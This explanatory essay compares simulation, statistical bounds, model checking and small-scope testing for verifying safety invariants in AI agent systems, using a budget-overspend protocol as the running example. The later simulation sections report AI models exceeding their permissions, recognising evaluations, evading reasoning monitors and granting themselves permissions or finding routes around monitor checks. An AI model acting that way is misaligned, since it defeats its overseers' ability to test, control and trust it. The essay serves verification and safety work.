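# What a simulated safety invariant shows, and what model checking, proof, property-based testing and mutation testing add

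## Safety invariants, scenarios and the order of events

A safety invariant is a condition that must hold in every state a system can reach. On a railway, for example, no two trains may occupy the same stretch of track. An AI agent is a program in which a trained AI model, such as a language model, proposes actions and other software carries them out. The usual examples of safety invariants for agents are limits. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) mentions a purchasing agent that may spend at most $500 and a research coordinator that may make at most 100 paid calls to outside services.

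Designers often check such a limit by simulation. They write down several scenarios, run the system or a description of it through each, and check whether it ever exceeds the limit. If it never does, they report that the rule held in every scenario. That report can be accurate and still leave most of the system's possible behavior unchecked, because agents usually run as a distributed system, meaning several programs on several machines that exchange messages and can fail independently. The same events can then happen in a huge number of orders, and a simulation tries only some of them. Model checking, in which a computer works through every state that a finite description allows, and mathematical proof both aim to cover all of them.

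### States, steps and runs

Much of the vocabulary goes back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). Lamport wanted to prove facts about programs with several processes running at the same time, and started from a small example. A producer puts messages into a buffer that has room for b of them, and a consumer takes messages out. The number of messages in the buffer must never fall below 0 or rise above b. The program runs one step at a time, with either process picked to take each step. Each series of picks produces one interleaving, an order in which the steps of several concurrent processes can occur.

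A state is a snapshot of everything in the system that can change, written as a value for each variable. A step is one indivisible change from one state to the next. A run begins in a permitted starting state and takes one step after another, and a state is reachable if some run arrives at it. A formal model describes a system mathematically as states and allowed steps, and its state space is the set of all its reachable states. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) defines an invariant as a formula that is "true in all states of all possible executions". *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) applies the same definition to the protocols through which AI agents call tools and delegate work, with invariants such as "an agent never passes on a permission it did not itself have". A liveness property, by contrast, requires that something eventually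 happens, for example that every request gets an answer.

A scenario is much narrower than any of this. It is one chosen starting state with one chosen sequence of inputs, faults and timings.

A designer might claim that an invariant held in these runs, or that it holds in every reachable state. The first claim covers only the states that the simulation visited. If the simulation is faithful, those states are all reachable, so the second claim implies the first. Inferring the second from the first requires some reason to think that the unvisited reachable states are like the visited ones. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) draws the same distinction using whole runs instead of states. It treats a property as a set of runs, and a program has the property when every one of its runs belongs to that set. Even if ten thousand simulated runs belong to the set, the program may have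 other runs outside it.

A single failing run is enough to refute a safety invariant. Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, a violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point in the run, and nothing that happens later can repair it. A counterexample can therefore be a finite sequence of steps that ends in a state where the invariant is false.

### A budget of two payments

Zhu and Wang's study combines proof, model checking and crash experiments. It opens with a small example of a failure. A coordinator has permission for two payments and gives one unit of budget to each of two workers. The first worker spends its unit. The second sends a payment request but gets no reply. The coordinator assumes the second worker has failed, takes back its unit and lets the first worker spend it. The second worker's payment then completes, which brings the total to three payments when only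 two were permitted.

Without the workers, the example reduces to one controller program, a budget of 2 units and three payment requests. Three kinds of step are possible:

- **Send.** The controller may send a request that it has not yet sent, provided a unit is available. Sending reserves that unit. If no unit is available, the controller refuses the request.
- **Land.** A sent request may land, which means that the money is paid. Each request can land at most once.
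- **Time out.** If a sent request has not landed, the controller may stop waiting for it. The request itself is still out there and may land later.

Two protocols differ only in what the controller does with a reserved unit at a timeout. Under the unsafe protocol, the controller refunds the unit so that another request can use it, while under the safe protocol it keeps the unit reserved. The safety invariant for both protocols is that at most 2 payments land.

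A designer might reasonably try three scenarios. In one, the controller sends requests 1 and 2, and both land. In another, it sends requests 1 and 2, refuses request 3 because no unit is left, and the two sent requests land. Neither of these contains a timeout, so the two protocols behave identically in them, and passing them gives no evidence about the rule on which the protocols differ.

In the remaining scenario, request 1 times out and never lands, and the controller then turns to requests 2 and 3. Under the unsafe protocol, it has two units again and sends both requests, which both land, for a total of two payments. Under the safe protocol, one unit is still tied up, so request 2 lands and the controller refuses request 3, for a total of one payment. Both protocols pass, and on this evidence the unsafe protocol looks like the better design because it completed more requests with the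 same budget.

Here is a run of seven steps that breaks it.

| Step | Units available | Sent requests that can still land | Payments landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | none | 0 |
| 1. Send 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Time out 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Send 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | 0 |
| 4. Send 3 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| 5. Land 2 | 0 | 1, 3 | 1 |
| 6. Land 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 7. Land 1, late | 0 | none | 3 |

The first six steps are the same as the third scenario under the unsafe protocol, so the simulation stopped one step before the invariant failed. The refund at step 2 is the mistake, but the invariant stays true until step 7. Throughout the run, the controller never sends without an available unit, and its count of units never goes below zero. A designer who monitored only that count would see nothing wrong, even though the run overspends.

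This run cannot happen under the safe protocol. After step 2 only one unit is available, request 2 takes it, and the controller refuses request 3. Request 1 can still take effect late, bringing the total to two. This rules out one bad run but does not show that the safe protocol has no others.

### How fast the orders multiply

Take two processes, A with steps A1 and A2, and B with steps B1 and B2. Each process must keep its own order, but the steps of the other can fall anywhere in between. There are six interleavings:

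A1 A2 B1 B2, A1 B1 A2 B2, A1 B1 B2 A2, B1 A1 A2 B2, B1 A1 B2 A2, B1 B2 A1 A2.

*Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (Bindal, Bansal and Lal, 2012) gives the number of interleavings of n processes with k steps each as (nk)! / (k!)^n. Two processes of 10 steps fill 20 places in the sequence. Choosing which 10 places belong to the first process determines the whole interleaving, because neither process can reorder its own steps, and there are 184,756 ways to choose. Adding a third process of 10 steps raises the number to about 5.55 trillion. At a thousand test runs per second, running every interleaving would take about three minutes for two processes and about 176 years for three. The number also grows quickly with the length of the processes. Bindal and colleagues point out that two processes of 100 steps each have around 10^59 interleavings.

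Lamport wrote in a 1977 paper that this growth makes exhaustive testing of such programs impossible, and in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025) he still gives it as the reason for turning to proof.

The formula overcounts the possible orders because it assumes that every process can always take its next step, when often a process has to wait. In the seven-step run, request 1 has three steps (send, time out, land) and the other two requests have two each, which gives 7! / (3! × 2! × 2!) = 210 interleavings. The budget rules out the 114 in which all three sends come before the timeout has returned a unit. The other 96 are all possible under the unsafe protocol, and all end with three payments.

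Different interleavings also often lead to the same state. "Land 2, land 3" and "land 3, land 2" leave the budget example in the same state, and what a program can do next depends only on its current state. If a state recorded only how far each of two 10-step processes had got, the 184,756 possible orders would pass through just 11 × 11 = 121 states. Real states also hold data, which can depend on the order in which the processes accessed it, so the reduction is usually smaller. Computer Things' *What makes concurrency so hard?* (2024), a newsletter essay, still puts complex concurrent systems at millions or tens of millions of states.

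### Lost, late and repeated messages

Reordering the steps of the three scenarios would never have exposed the unsafe protocol. Each scenario contains at most two landings, so no order of its steps produces a third payment. All three lack the late landing. Network faults add events like this, and each one can occur at many points in the order. As Computer Things notes, if one step can end in three ways (sending one message, sending another, or crashing), the number of possible runs triples.

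*Challenges with distributed systems*, an essay from Amazon Web Services, breaks a request and its reply into eight steps. The client puts the request on the network, the network delivers it, the server checks it, and the server updates its own state. The reply then goes through the same four steps in the other direction. Any step can fail while the rest of the system keeps working. In the essay's example, a game makes four calls to a remote server and each call has five possible outcomes, so 10 test scenarios become 10 × 4 × 5 = 200. That count varies only one call at a time. If the outcomes of the four calls can combine freely, each scenario has 5^4 = 625 versions, and the 10 scenarios become 6,250.

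One of the five outcomes is "unknown", which is what a timeout means. Stripe, an online payment company, warns programmers in its guide *Advanced error handling* that a client whose connection fails may be unable to tell whether Stripe received or executed the request, and that restoring the connection does not resolve the uncertainty.

Zhu and Wang show why no waiting time is long enough for the controller to refund the unit safely. Suppose that the controller has sent a request and heard nothing for a minute. In one possible run, the request never reached the payment service. In another, the payment went through and the reply is on its way. The controller can't tell these runs apart, so any rule that refunds the unit in the first, where a refund is harmless, also refunds it in the second, where it is harmful. A longer wait may make the harmful run rarer but can't rule it out. This also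 shows a second way for the unsafe protocol to fail, which the small example leaves out, in which request 1 arrives promptly, its reply is lost, and the controller refunds a unit that has already been spent.

Duplication breaks a different assumption. If the network duplicates request 1, or a client resends it too soon, and both copies take effect, even the safe protocol can end with three payments, two from request 1 and one from request 2. The usual defence is an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request so that the receiver carries it out only once. Stripe supports these keys but may delete them after 24 hours, and a retry that reuses a deleted key can make a new payment. Idempotency keys don't help the unsafe protocol, because its three payments come from three different requests, each with its own key. As Zhu and Wang observe, a key that stops one request from taking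 effect twice does not stop two requests from spending the same unit.

The budget example treats sending a request and reserving its unit as one step. A real controller writes the reservation to a database and sends the message separately, and it can crash in between. If it sends first, it may restart with its database still showing two units available after a request has gone out, and the safe protocol then overspends. If it writes first, a crash can leave a unit reserved for a request that was never sent. That unit is lost, but the invariant still holds, which is why Zhu and Wang's protocol writes first. A similar problem arises when two copies of the controller share one budget and checking for a unit is a separate step from taking it. Both copies can read "1 available" before either subtracts the unit, and both then send.

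## Simulation: what a set of passed scenarios supports

A designer who reports that the budget rule held in 1,000 simulated runs may have replayed a few handwritten scenarios, run every combination of a few settings, or chosen the events in each run at random. These methods support different conclusions, even when every run passes.

### Fixed scenarios

A deterministic simulator produces the same run every time it replays a scenario, so replaying one budget scenario a thousand times shows nothing that the first run did not. Passing a fixed set of scenarios shows only that the invariant held in every state those runs visited.

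Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, tested a simulated AI agent that plans military medical evacuations. A monitor between the agent and its tools tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world and blocks any that would break a rule. The team wrote nine scenarios in which an attack leads to a forbidden outcome, and nine harmless ones. All nine attacks succeeded without the monitor and none succeeded with it, and the monitor let every harmless scenario through.

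The team also replayed each of the 18 scenarios 1,000 times. This gave them 65,000 measurements of the monitor's speed, which varies between replays, but no further evidence that the monitor blocks the right actions. A second set of 18 scenarios, about supply convoys, produced identical results, but the team had built each one as a twin of an evacuation scenario and notes that the agreement "does not double the sample".

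In other kinds of engineering, a passed test often covers similar cases too. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 30. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this reasoning doesn't carry over to software, because software fails on specific combinations of events, not when some measurable load gets too high. In the budget example, a passing scenario and a run that overspends have the same first six steps.

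Hand-written scenarios also test only what their author thought of. Two rules in the evacuation monitor forbid a launch without clearance or without launch authority, but neither fired in these scenarios because no attack omitted a clearance. The perfect score is therefore no evidence that either rule works.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026; separate from their budget study) presents a protocol for agents that rewrite, copy and replace their own software. One aim is to prevent an agent with a budget of 100 units from turning into two agents with 100 units each. The protocol gave the right result in all 32 test cases, allowing 14 and refusing 18. A simpler rule, which checks each new version separately against its parent's limits, got 29 right. One of its three errors was to give two copies the full budget each. Without those three cases, the simpler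 rule would also have had a perfect score.

Generating more scenarios doesn't necessarily close such gaps. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) used language models to write 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, then checked how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios covered. Scenarios written from a structured description of the industry and its rules covered 48.3% of the requirements, while those written from a list of typical users covered 33.1%. An agent could pass every scenario in either set and still be untested on more than half of the requirements.

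### Every combination of a few factors

A more systematic designer lists the factors that seem to matter and runs every combination. Suppose that the budget controller considers request 3 only after each of the first two requests has landed or timed out. The designer might vary whether request 1 times out, whether request 2 times out, and whether timed-out requests land late or never. That makes eight combinations. Under the unsafe protocol, which refunds the unit at a timeout, they produce these numbers of payments:

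| Requests that time out | Payments if they never land | Payments if they land late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Request 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Request 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Requests 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 |

Three of the eight combinations break the limit of two. A designer who assumed that timed-out requests never land would have run only the middle column, and the unsafe protocol would have passed every scenario. Running all eight supports a claim about every combination of the listed factors, with everything else as the simulation fixed it. Three in eight is not a failure rate, because some of the combinations may almost never occur in practice.

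Zhu and Wang ran a test of this kind on the order of events. In their protocol, two new versions of an agent may compete to replace the old one. Five two-way choices set the order. Three determine which version goes first at the proposal, certification and reservation stages. The fourth determines whether the winner or the loser tries to commit first, and the fifth whether the new version or the replaced one then tries to act first. In all 32 combinations, exactly one version won and the protocol refused the replaced version's attempt to act.

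The test issues one command at a time, and Zhu and Wang say that it supports no claim about "arbitrary thread, filesystem, or distributed executions". Each competitor has four steps (propose, certify, reserve, commit), so the steps of two competitors can interleave in 8! / (4! × 4!) = 70 ways. Four yes-or-no choices can select at most 16 of these. The protocol may make some of the others impossible, but the test can't establish that. In a real deployment, each step would also consist of many smaller steps on different machines.

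In the same paper, Zhu and Wang report a crash test in which they killed the program at 16 chosen points while it was saving a replacement to disk. It recovered the complete old state 12 times and the complete new state 4 times, and never a mixture. They limit this result to their particular way of writing files. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability must be explicit to be useful. Zhu and Wang make their claim explicit by listing the cases, giving a result for each, and stating what the list omits.

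Some researchers use arguments to cover the orders they have not run. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes RiskGate, a program that puts each action an AI agent proposes through a series of checks. Any check can block the action, and no later check can reverse a block. For a single action, this follows directly from how the code works. But RiskGate handles many actions at once, and for that case the paper makes three observations: each evaluation has its own decision variable, which no other evaluation can change; locks protect the data that evaluations share; and a background process that adjusts RiskGate's thresholds can only make them stricter.

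Marín and Chaudhary write that these observations are "not a substitute for a formal proof". They leave open what happens if a check hangs without reporting an error, if someone changes the settings halfway through an evaluation, or if a hostile scheduler keeps a process waiting for a lock. They also leave experiments to later work, so no measurements support the argument.

Even if the argument is right, it would not protect a budget. It shows that concurrency can't turn a block into a permission within one evaluation, but a budget requires keeping a total over many actions within a limit. The RiskGate paper accepts that simultaneous updates to shared counters may make risk estimates slightly less accurate. In a budget, an inaccurate counter can lead to overspending.

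### Random runs and the rule of three

With random sampling, a designer can draw conclusions about runs that nobody has tried. Suppose that the runs are independent and that each has the same probability p of breaking the invariant. One run passes with probability 1 − p, and n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n passes, set that probability to 5%:

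(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, gives the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent runs without a failure. For 1,000 passes, the bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were above 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 runs all passing would have been less than 5%. This is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.3%.

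Now suppose that each payment request has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of timing out, and that every timed-out request still goes through later. Under the unsafe protocol, a run ends with three payments if request 1 or request 2 times out, because either refund lets request 3 go out. Whether request 3 times out makes no difference, because no request follows it. The failure rate is therefore 1 − 0.999², or about 0.2%.

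The probability that 1,000 runs all pass is then 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%. Roughly one designer in seven who ran this test would see a perfect score for a protocol that overspends once in every 500 runs. The bound of 0.3% would still be correct, since the true rate is 0.2%, but the designer would be wrong to conclude from the perfect score that the rate is zero. The designer would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

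The bound applies only to the distribution that produced the runs. If timeouts rise to 1 request in 20 during a network outage, the unsafe protocol overspends in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of runs, more than thirty times the bound. If the simulator never lets a timed-out request take effect, the protocol will pass no matter how many runs the designer adds. The bound also assumes that runs are independent, so a thousand runs with the same random seed count as one.

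The monitor blocked all nine attacks that Kekatos and colleagues wrote by hand. Using the Wilson formula, which is related to the rule of three, they give a 95% interval of 0 to 29.9% for the share of attacks that would get through. Even this wide interval overstates what the nine attacks show, because the formula assumes random sampling. The team then randomly generated 400 scenarios for each of the two missions, varying distances, deadlines, permissions and the position of irrelevant actions. The monitor missed no attacks and refused no harmless runs, which gave upper limits of 1.8% and 2.0% on the rates of these two errors. Those limits fit a split of about 210 attacks and 190 harmless runs.

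All the generated attacks came from seven families that the team had thought of. After finishing the rest of the evaluation, the team looked for ways around the monitor and found three tools that could store a patient's record without passing the check on where records may go. An attacker could, for example, open a channel to a forbidden partner before any protected record existed and then create the record, without triggering any rule. The team fixed the tools and reran every experiment, but 400 random scenarios per mission had not exposed the problem. The 1.8% limit holds for attacks like those in the generator, so it does not cover an attack like this.

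### Very low failure rates

By the rule of three, a bound of one in a million takes 3 million clean runs and a bound of one in a billion takes 3 billion. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a requirement for systems such as flight controls that the probability of failure in a 10-hour mission be no more than 10^-9, or about 10^10 hours between failures on average. Waiting for one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years on a single test machine and 114 years on 10,000 machines. To tell this system reliably from one that is ten times worse, the test would have to run until the third failure, which takes 342 years even with 10,000 machines.

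Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone with no prior opinion, after seeing a program run for T hours without failing, should give it a probability of T / (T + t) of surviving a further t hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is thus an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a further billion hours, the observer would first have to see a billion hours without failure.

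Other evidence can justify a more optimistic prior belief, but then the test adds little. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours must essentially have believed that before the test.

Such demanding requirements can be reasonable when a system runs often enough. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours still gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Similarly, if an agent completes ten million simulated runs without a violation, the upper bound on its violation rate is 3 in 10 million, so an operator with a million real runs a day could still see a violation every three or four days.

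Unlike a flight test, a simulation can run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. At one input a month, it falls to 16 days. They exclude such systems because flight computers handle ten or more inputs a second, but an agent that makes a few payments a day is much closer to the slow case. Fast simulation can therefore establish quite low failure rates for some agents. The simulated inputs must still resemble the real ones and something must judge each result correctly, and running the simulator faster doesn't help with either.

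Measuring two more common events and multiplying their rates can replace a long test for their combination only if the events are independent. If 1 in 1,000 requests times out and 1 in 1,000 lands very late, independence would give the combination a probability of one in a million. But a single overloaded server can cause both, which makes the combination far more common. Butler and Finelli raise the same objection to systems that run several separately written versions of a program and take a vote. They describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, in which versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

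Passed scenarios become weaker evidence when the system changes. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, so high confidence in the repaired program requires another long period without failures. Agent systems change often. Kekatos and colleagues point out that organisations buy AI models that the vendor updates on its own schedule. Runs that passed with last month's model are weaker evidence about this month's, particularly for rules that depend on the model's choices.

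### Rules enforced by code and rules left to the AI model

Code enforces the budget rule. However many payments the AI model proposes, the controller sends a request only when a unit is available. Other rules have no such check in code. For example, "pay an invoice only if the goods were satisfactory" and "do not mislead the customer" may depend entirely on the model's judgement.

Most of the evacuation experiments used a scripted planner in place of an AI model. In one experiment, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the script with Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, and changed nothing else. They ran it with and without a planted malicious instruction, and with and without the monitor, 12 times in each of the four combinations. Without the monitor, the model reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs with the instruction and 1 of 12 without it. With the monitor, it never reached one, though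 with only 12 runs per combination, the upper confidence limit on the rate is still 24.2%.

A larger experiment used 400 runs and a scripted planner that didn't know the rules. The planner broke a rule in 77.0% of runs without the monitor and in none with it, which puts the upper limit on the violation rate with the monitor at 1.0%. The swap to a language model adds evidence that the monitor works on tool calls written by a real model, which the larger experiment lacks. The team acknowledges that the swap provides little evidence about how language models behave in general.

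When code enforces a rule, the AI model only supplies inputs to that code, so testers can replace the model with a script, a random generator or a deliberate attacker. If the code upholds the rule for every possible input, the rule holds whichever model the operator installs, provided the model can't bypass the code or change what the code relies on. In an early version of the evacuation system, the agent could grant itself the permission that the monitor required and then release a patient's record. The team fixed this by making the monitor check who had issued each permission.

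When a rule depends on the model's choices, inferring from tests to deployment also assumes that the model behaves the same way in both. Recent models give reason to doubt this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement reports a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

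But GPT-6 Astra was also much more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to mention in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation, according to the news site Transformer. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded from its own tests that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment. OpenAI expanded the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

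Test recognition can weaken the bound given by the rule of three. Suppose that a model recognises a test with probability r and always follows a safety rule when it does. When it doesn't, it breaks the rule with probability q. A test run then fails with probability (1 − r) × q, and n clean runs show only that q is below about 3 / (n × (1 − r)), or give no bound at all if the model recognises every test. If it recognises 90% of tests, only about 100 of 1,000 clean runs are ones in which it didn't recognise the test, and the bound on q rises from 0.3% to 3%.

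Testers can't discard every recognised run, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Transformer makes this point about GPT-6 Astra, which puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did. So r is unknown, and so is the true bound.

None of this proves that GPT-6 Astra behaves worse outside tests. If it follows its instructions equally well everywhere, the 0% is representative, but a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test would get the same score. Test recognition matters less for the budget rule, because the model's good behaviour in a test doesn't change the controller's code. The model might still send patterns of requests in deployment that it never sent in tests, so tests of the controller should also use inputs from other sources.

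### What simulation does well

Simulation is often the easiest way to find a fault. The first random scenarios in the evacuation study exposed one that the hand-written scenarios could not. Two parts of the monitor looked up the same permission under different names. The hand-written attack of this kind contained no permission, so both lookups failed, as they should have. The harmless random scenarios contained a valid permission, but the monitor wrongly refused all 33. Tuan and Sanyal describe a Vietnamese bank's screening agent that missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. Their simulation then revealed the cause, a misconfigured rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

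Simulation can also show behavior that nobody planned, so it is a good idea to use a real AI model in some of the runs. During a live run in the evacuation study, the agent happened to find the order of steps that got around the location check, without anyone guiding it.

When designers know the distribution of events, they can also use simulation to estimate how often outcomes occur, including the drawbacks of a safeguard. An operator with a year of network logs can measure how often requests time out and how many of those go through late. A simulation based on those figures can estimate how often the safe protocol would hold back a unit for a payment that never happens. In the 400-run evacuation experiment, the monitor prevented every violation but reduced the share of missions that delivered the patient's record from 100% to 85%. In the 60 missions that failed, the agent could not reach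 any permitted destination.

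## Model checking: every reachable state within a finite scope

A simulation catches the unsafe protocol only if the designer thinks of the late landing or a random run contains one. Model checking depends on neither, because a program called a model checker tests the invariant in every state the formal model can reach. The designer first sets a scope, which is a set of finite limits such as two units of budget and three requests, so that the search can finish. The result covers every order of events for three requests, but not for four.

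### The search

A state of the budget example has to record what has happened to each request. Under the unsafe protocol, a request can be unsent, sent, landed, refunded or landed after a refund. A refunded request is one that timed out and whose unit the controller took back, but it can still land. These statuses determine the number of available units, which is 2 minus the number of requests that the controller has sent and not refunded.

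*Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes how the model checker TLC searches. TLC keeps a set of the states it has visited and a queue of the states whose successors it has not yet computed.

1. Generate every permitted starting state, test the invariant in each, and put them all in the visited set and the queue. The budget example has one starting state, with three unsent requests and two units.
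2. Take the state at the front of the queue and generate every state that a single step can lead to. The starting state has three successors, one for each request that the controller could send first.
3. Ignore any successor that is already in the visited set, and test the invariant in the others. If it is false, stop and report a counterexample. If it is true, add the state to the visited set, with a pointer back to the state it came from, and to the end of the queue.
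4. Return to step 2 unless the queue is empty. An empty queue means that the invariant holds in every reachable state.

New states go to the end of the queue, so the search processes every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on. This method is called breadth-first search. The first violation it reaches is as close to the start as possible, so following the pointers back gives a shortest counterexample. Yu and colleagues say this is guaranteed only when TLC uses a single thread, because parallel threads can get slightly ahead of each other.

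For the unsafe protocol with three requests, the invariant holds in all 95 states within six steps of the start. Another 15 states are seven steps away, and three of them violate the invariant because three payments have landed. TLC would stop at one of these violations and print a seven-step run like the one in the earlier table. Any counterexample needs at least seven steps: three sends, three landings, and a timeout that returns a unit before the third send. A search that continued past the first violation would find 117 reachable states, 7 of which violate the invariant.

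All 96 of the seven-step interleavings counted earlier end in the same state, which the checker tests only once.

Under the safe protocol, a timeout changes nothing that the formal model records, so each request is unsent, sent or landed, and at most two requests leave the unsent condition. That gives 19 reachable states, and the search empties its queue without finding a violation. If the formal model describes the protocol correctly, no run with a budget of two and three requests can violate the invariant. This is stronger than the earlier result, which showed only that the protocol avoided a violation in one bad run.

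The number of states is a poor measure of how thorough a check was. If the formal model of the safe protocol also recorded which requests had timed out, it would have 61 states instead of 19, but the payments would be the same.

TLC could still miss a reachable state. To save memory, it records a 64-bit fingerprint of each visited state instead of the state itself, so if two different states share a fingerprint, it skips the second. With a million states, the chance of any such collision is about 1 in 37 million, much smaller than the chance of a mistake in the formal model.

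### TLA+, Spin and P

TLC reads formal models written in TLA+, a language that Lamport designed. A TLA+ description is a mathematical formula that says which starting states and which steps are possible. The timeout in the unsafe protocol might look like this:

```
TimeOut(r) ==
    /\ status[r] = "sent"
    /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![r] = "refunded"]
    /\ units' = units + 1
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", and a prime marks a variable's value after the step. The formula allows a timeout only for a request in the "sent" condition, changes that request to "refunded", and adds one unit. For the safe protocol, a designer would replace the last two lines with a statement that both variables stay the same.

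TLC grew out of an attempt to prove that a protocol kept processors' memory consistent. According to Yu and colleagues, two person-years of work produced a 1,900-line description of the protocol and about 6,000 lines of proof, mostly about invariants. They wanted a tool that could find false invariants before anyone spent months trying to prove them. They did not expect it to replace proof, since the systems they were interested in were too large to check completely.

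Other checkers use languages closer to programming. Spin, which Gerard Holzmann created at Bell Labs, takes a description of processes that send messages through channels. In P, a designer writes each component as a state machine that reacts to messages from the others. The choice of language affects who can write and read the formal model more than it affects what a passing result means.

### How the state space grows

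If the budget stays at two, the unsafe protocol has 117 states for three requests, about 1.6 million for ten and about 344 billion for twenty. This growth, known as state explosion, is the main practical limit on model checking. The growth depends on the protocol as well as the scope. The safe protocol has only 801 states for twenty requests because the controller never sends more than two of them.

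Small decisions in the formal model can make the problem much worse. In *Where is the code for the state space traversal algorithm in TLC?* (2022), a discussion among TLA+ users, one participant recommends sets of three elements, or five at most, and warns against recording the order of operations. If each state in the budget example included a log of past steps, the 96 interleavings that now end in the same state would end in 96 different states.

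Symmetry reduction helps when some parts of a system are interchangeable. The budget rules treat all requests alike, so a state in which only request 1 has landed and the others are unsent is equivalent to one in which only request 2 has landed and the others are unsent. The checker can convert each new state to a standard form, for instance by sorting the requests' conditions, before looking it up in the visited set. The converted states differ only in how many requests are in each condition. This cuts the 117 states to 31 and the 344 billion to 1,221. But the designer must be right about the symmetry, because treating the requests as interchangeable could hide a violation if the controller favoured low-numbered requests or one payment were larger than the others.

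Partial-order reduction skips redundant orders of independent steps. Suppose ten workers each write one line to a private log that affects nothing else. The writes can happen in 3,628,800 orders and pass through 1,024 states, but every order leads to the same result. A checker such as Spin can follow one order, through 11 states, and skip the rest. This is valid only if no step enables, blocks or changes the effect of another, and none affects the invariant. The checker must also avoid postponing some other step forever. Two workers taking units from one budget are not independent, because whichever goes first may leave nothing for the other, so the checker must still try both orders.

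Symbolic checkers look for violations without listing states one by one. In bounded symbolic checking, the checker writes a formula for "some run of at most k steps from a permitted starting state reaches a violation" and passes it to a program that looks for values that make it true. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is none, no run of k steps or fewer breaks the invariant. For the unsafe protocol with three requests, the checker finds the overspend only if the bound is at least seven steps. A bound of nine would cover every run, since each request takes at most three steps, but many real systems can run indefinitely. Apalache, a checker of this kind for TLA+, can handle some formal models with far too many states for TLC to list, but its result is limited in run length as well as in size.

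### Is a small scope enough?

People check small systems in the hope that the small-scope hypothesis holds. Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, state it as the claim that testing a program on all inputs within some small scope finds a high proportion of its errors. A few requests are usually enough to trigger an error that can occur with a thousand.

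The budget example supports this hypothesis but also shows how it can mislead. With only two requests, the unsafe protocol has 25 reachable states and passes, because two requests can't produce three payments. A third request exposes the mistake. Changing the budget as well gives a fuller picture:

| Protocol | Budget | Requests | Reachable states | Violations | Shortest counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
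| Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 25 | 0 | none |
| Unsafe | 2 | 3 | 117 | 7 | 7 steps |
| Safe | 2 | 3 | 19 | 0 | none |
| Unsafe | 1 | 2 | 21 | 3 | 5 steps |
| Unsafe | 10 | 10 | 9,765,625 | 0 | none |

The violation needs one more request than there are units in the budget. A designer who copied a real budget of 10 into the formal model and checked ten requests would find no violation in nearly ten million states, even though the protocol is wrong. Reducing the budget to 1 reveals the same mistake in 21 states. When designers shrink a system, they should therefore shrink its limits too, so that a few requests can still exceed them.

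Several researchers have tested the hypothesis by planting faults in programs. In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues generated every legal input up to a certain size for programs that use linked data structures, and measured how many planted faults these inputs exposed. Oetsch and colleagues adapted the approach to programs written as logical rules. They created up to 300 mutants of each of 20 benchmark programs, where a mutant is a copy with one deliberate fault. They ran each mutant on every input within a scope and compared its output with the original's. They measured scope by the number of different constants in an input, such as node names in a graph.

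Small scopes did well overall, but the necessary size varied. For a program that finds which points in a network are connected, a scope of one constant caught 25% of the mutants, two caught 96% and three caught all of them. For a labyrinth puzzle, six constants caught 6%, seven caught 7% and eight caught 94%. Someone who stopped at seven because the seventh constant added only one percentage point would have left 93% of the mutants uncaught. These rates understate success for some programs, because a few mutants behaved exactly like the original and no input could have caught them.

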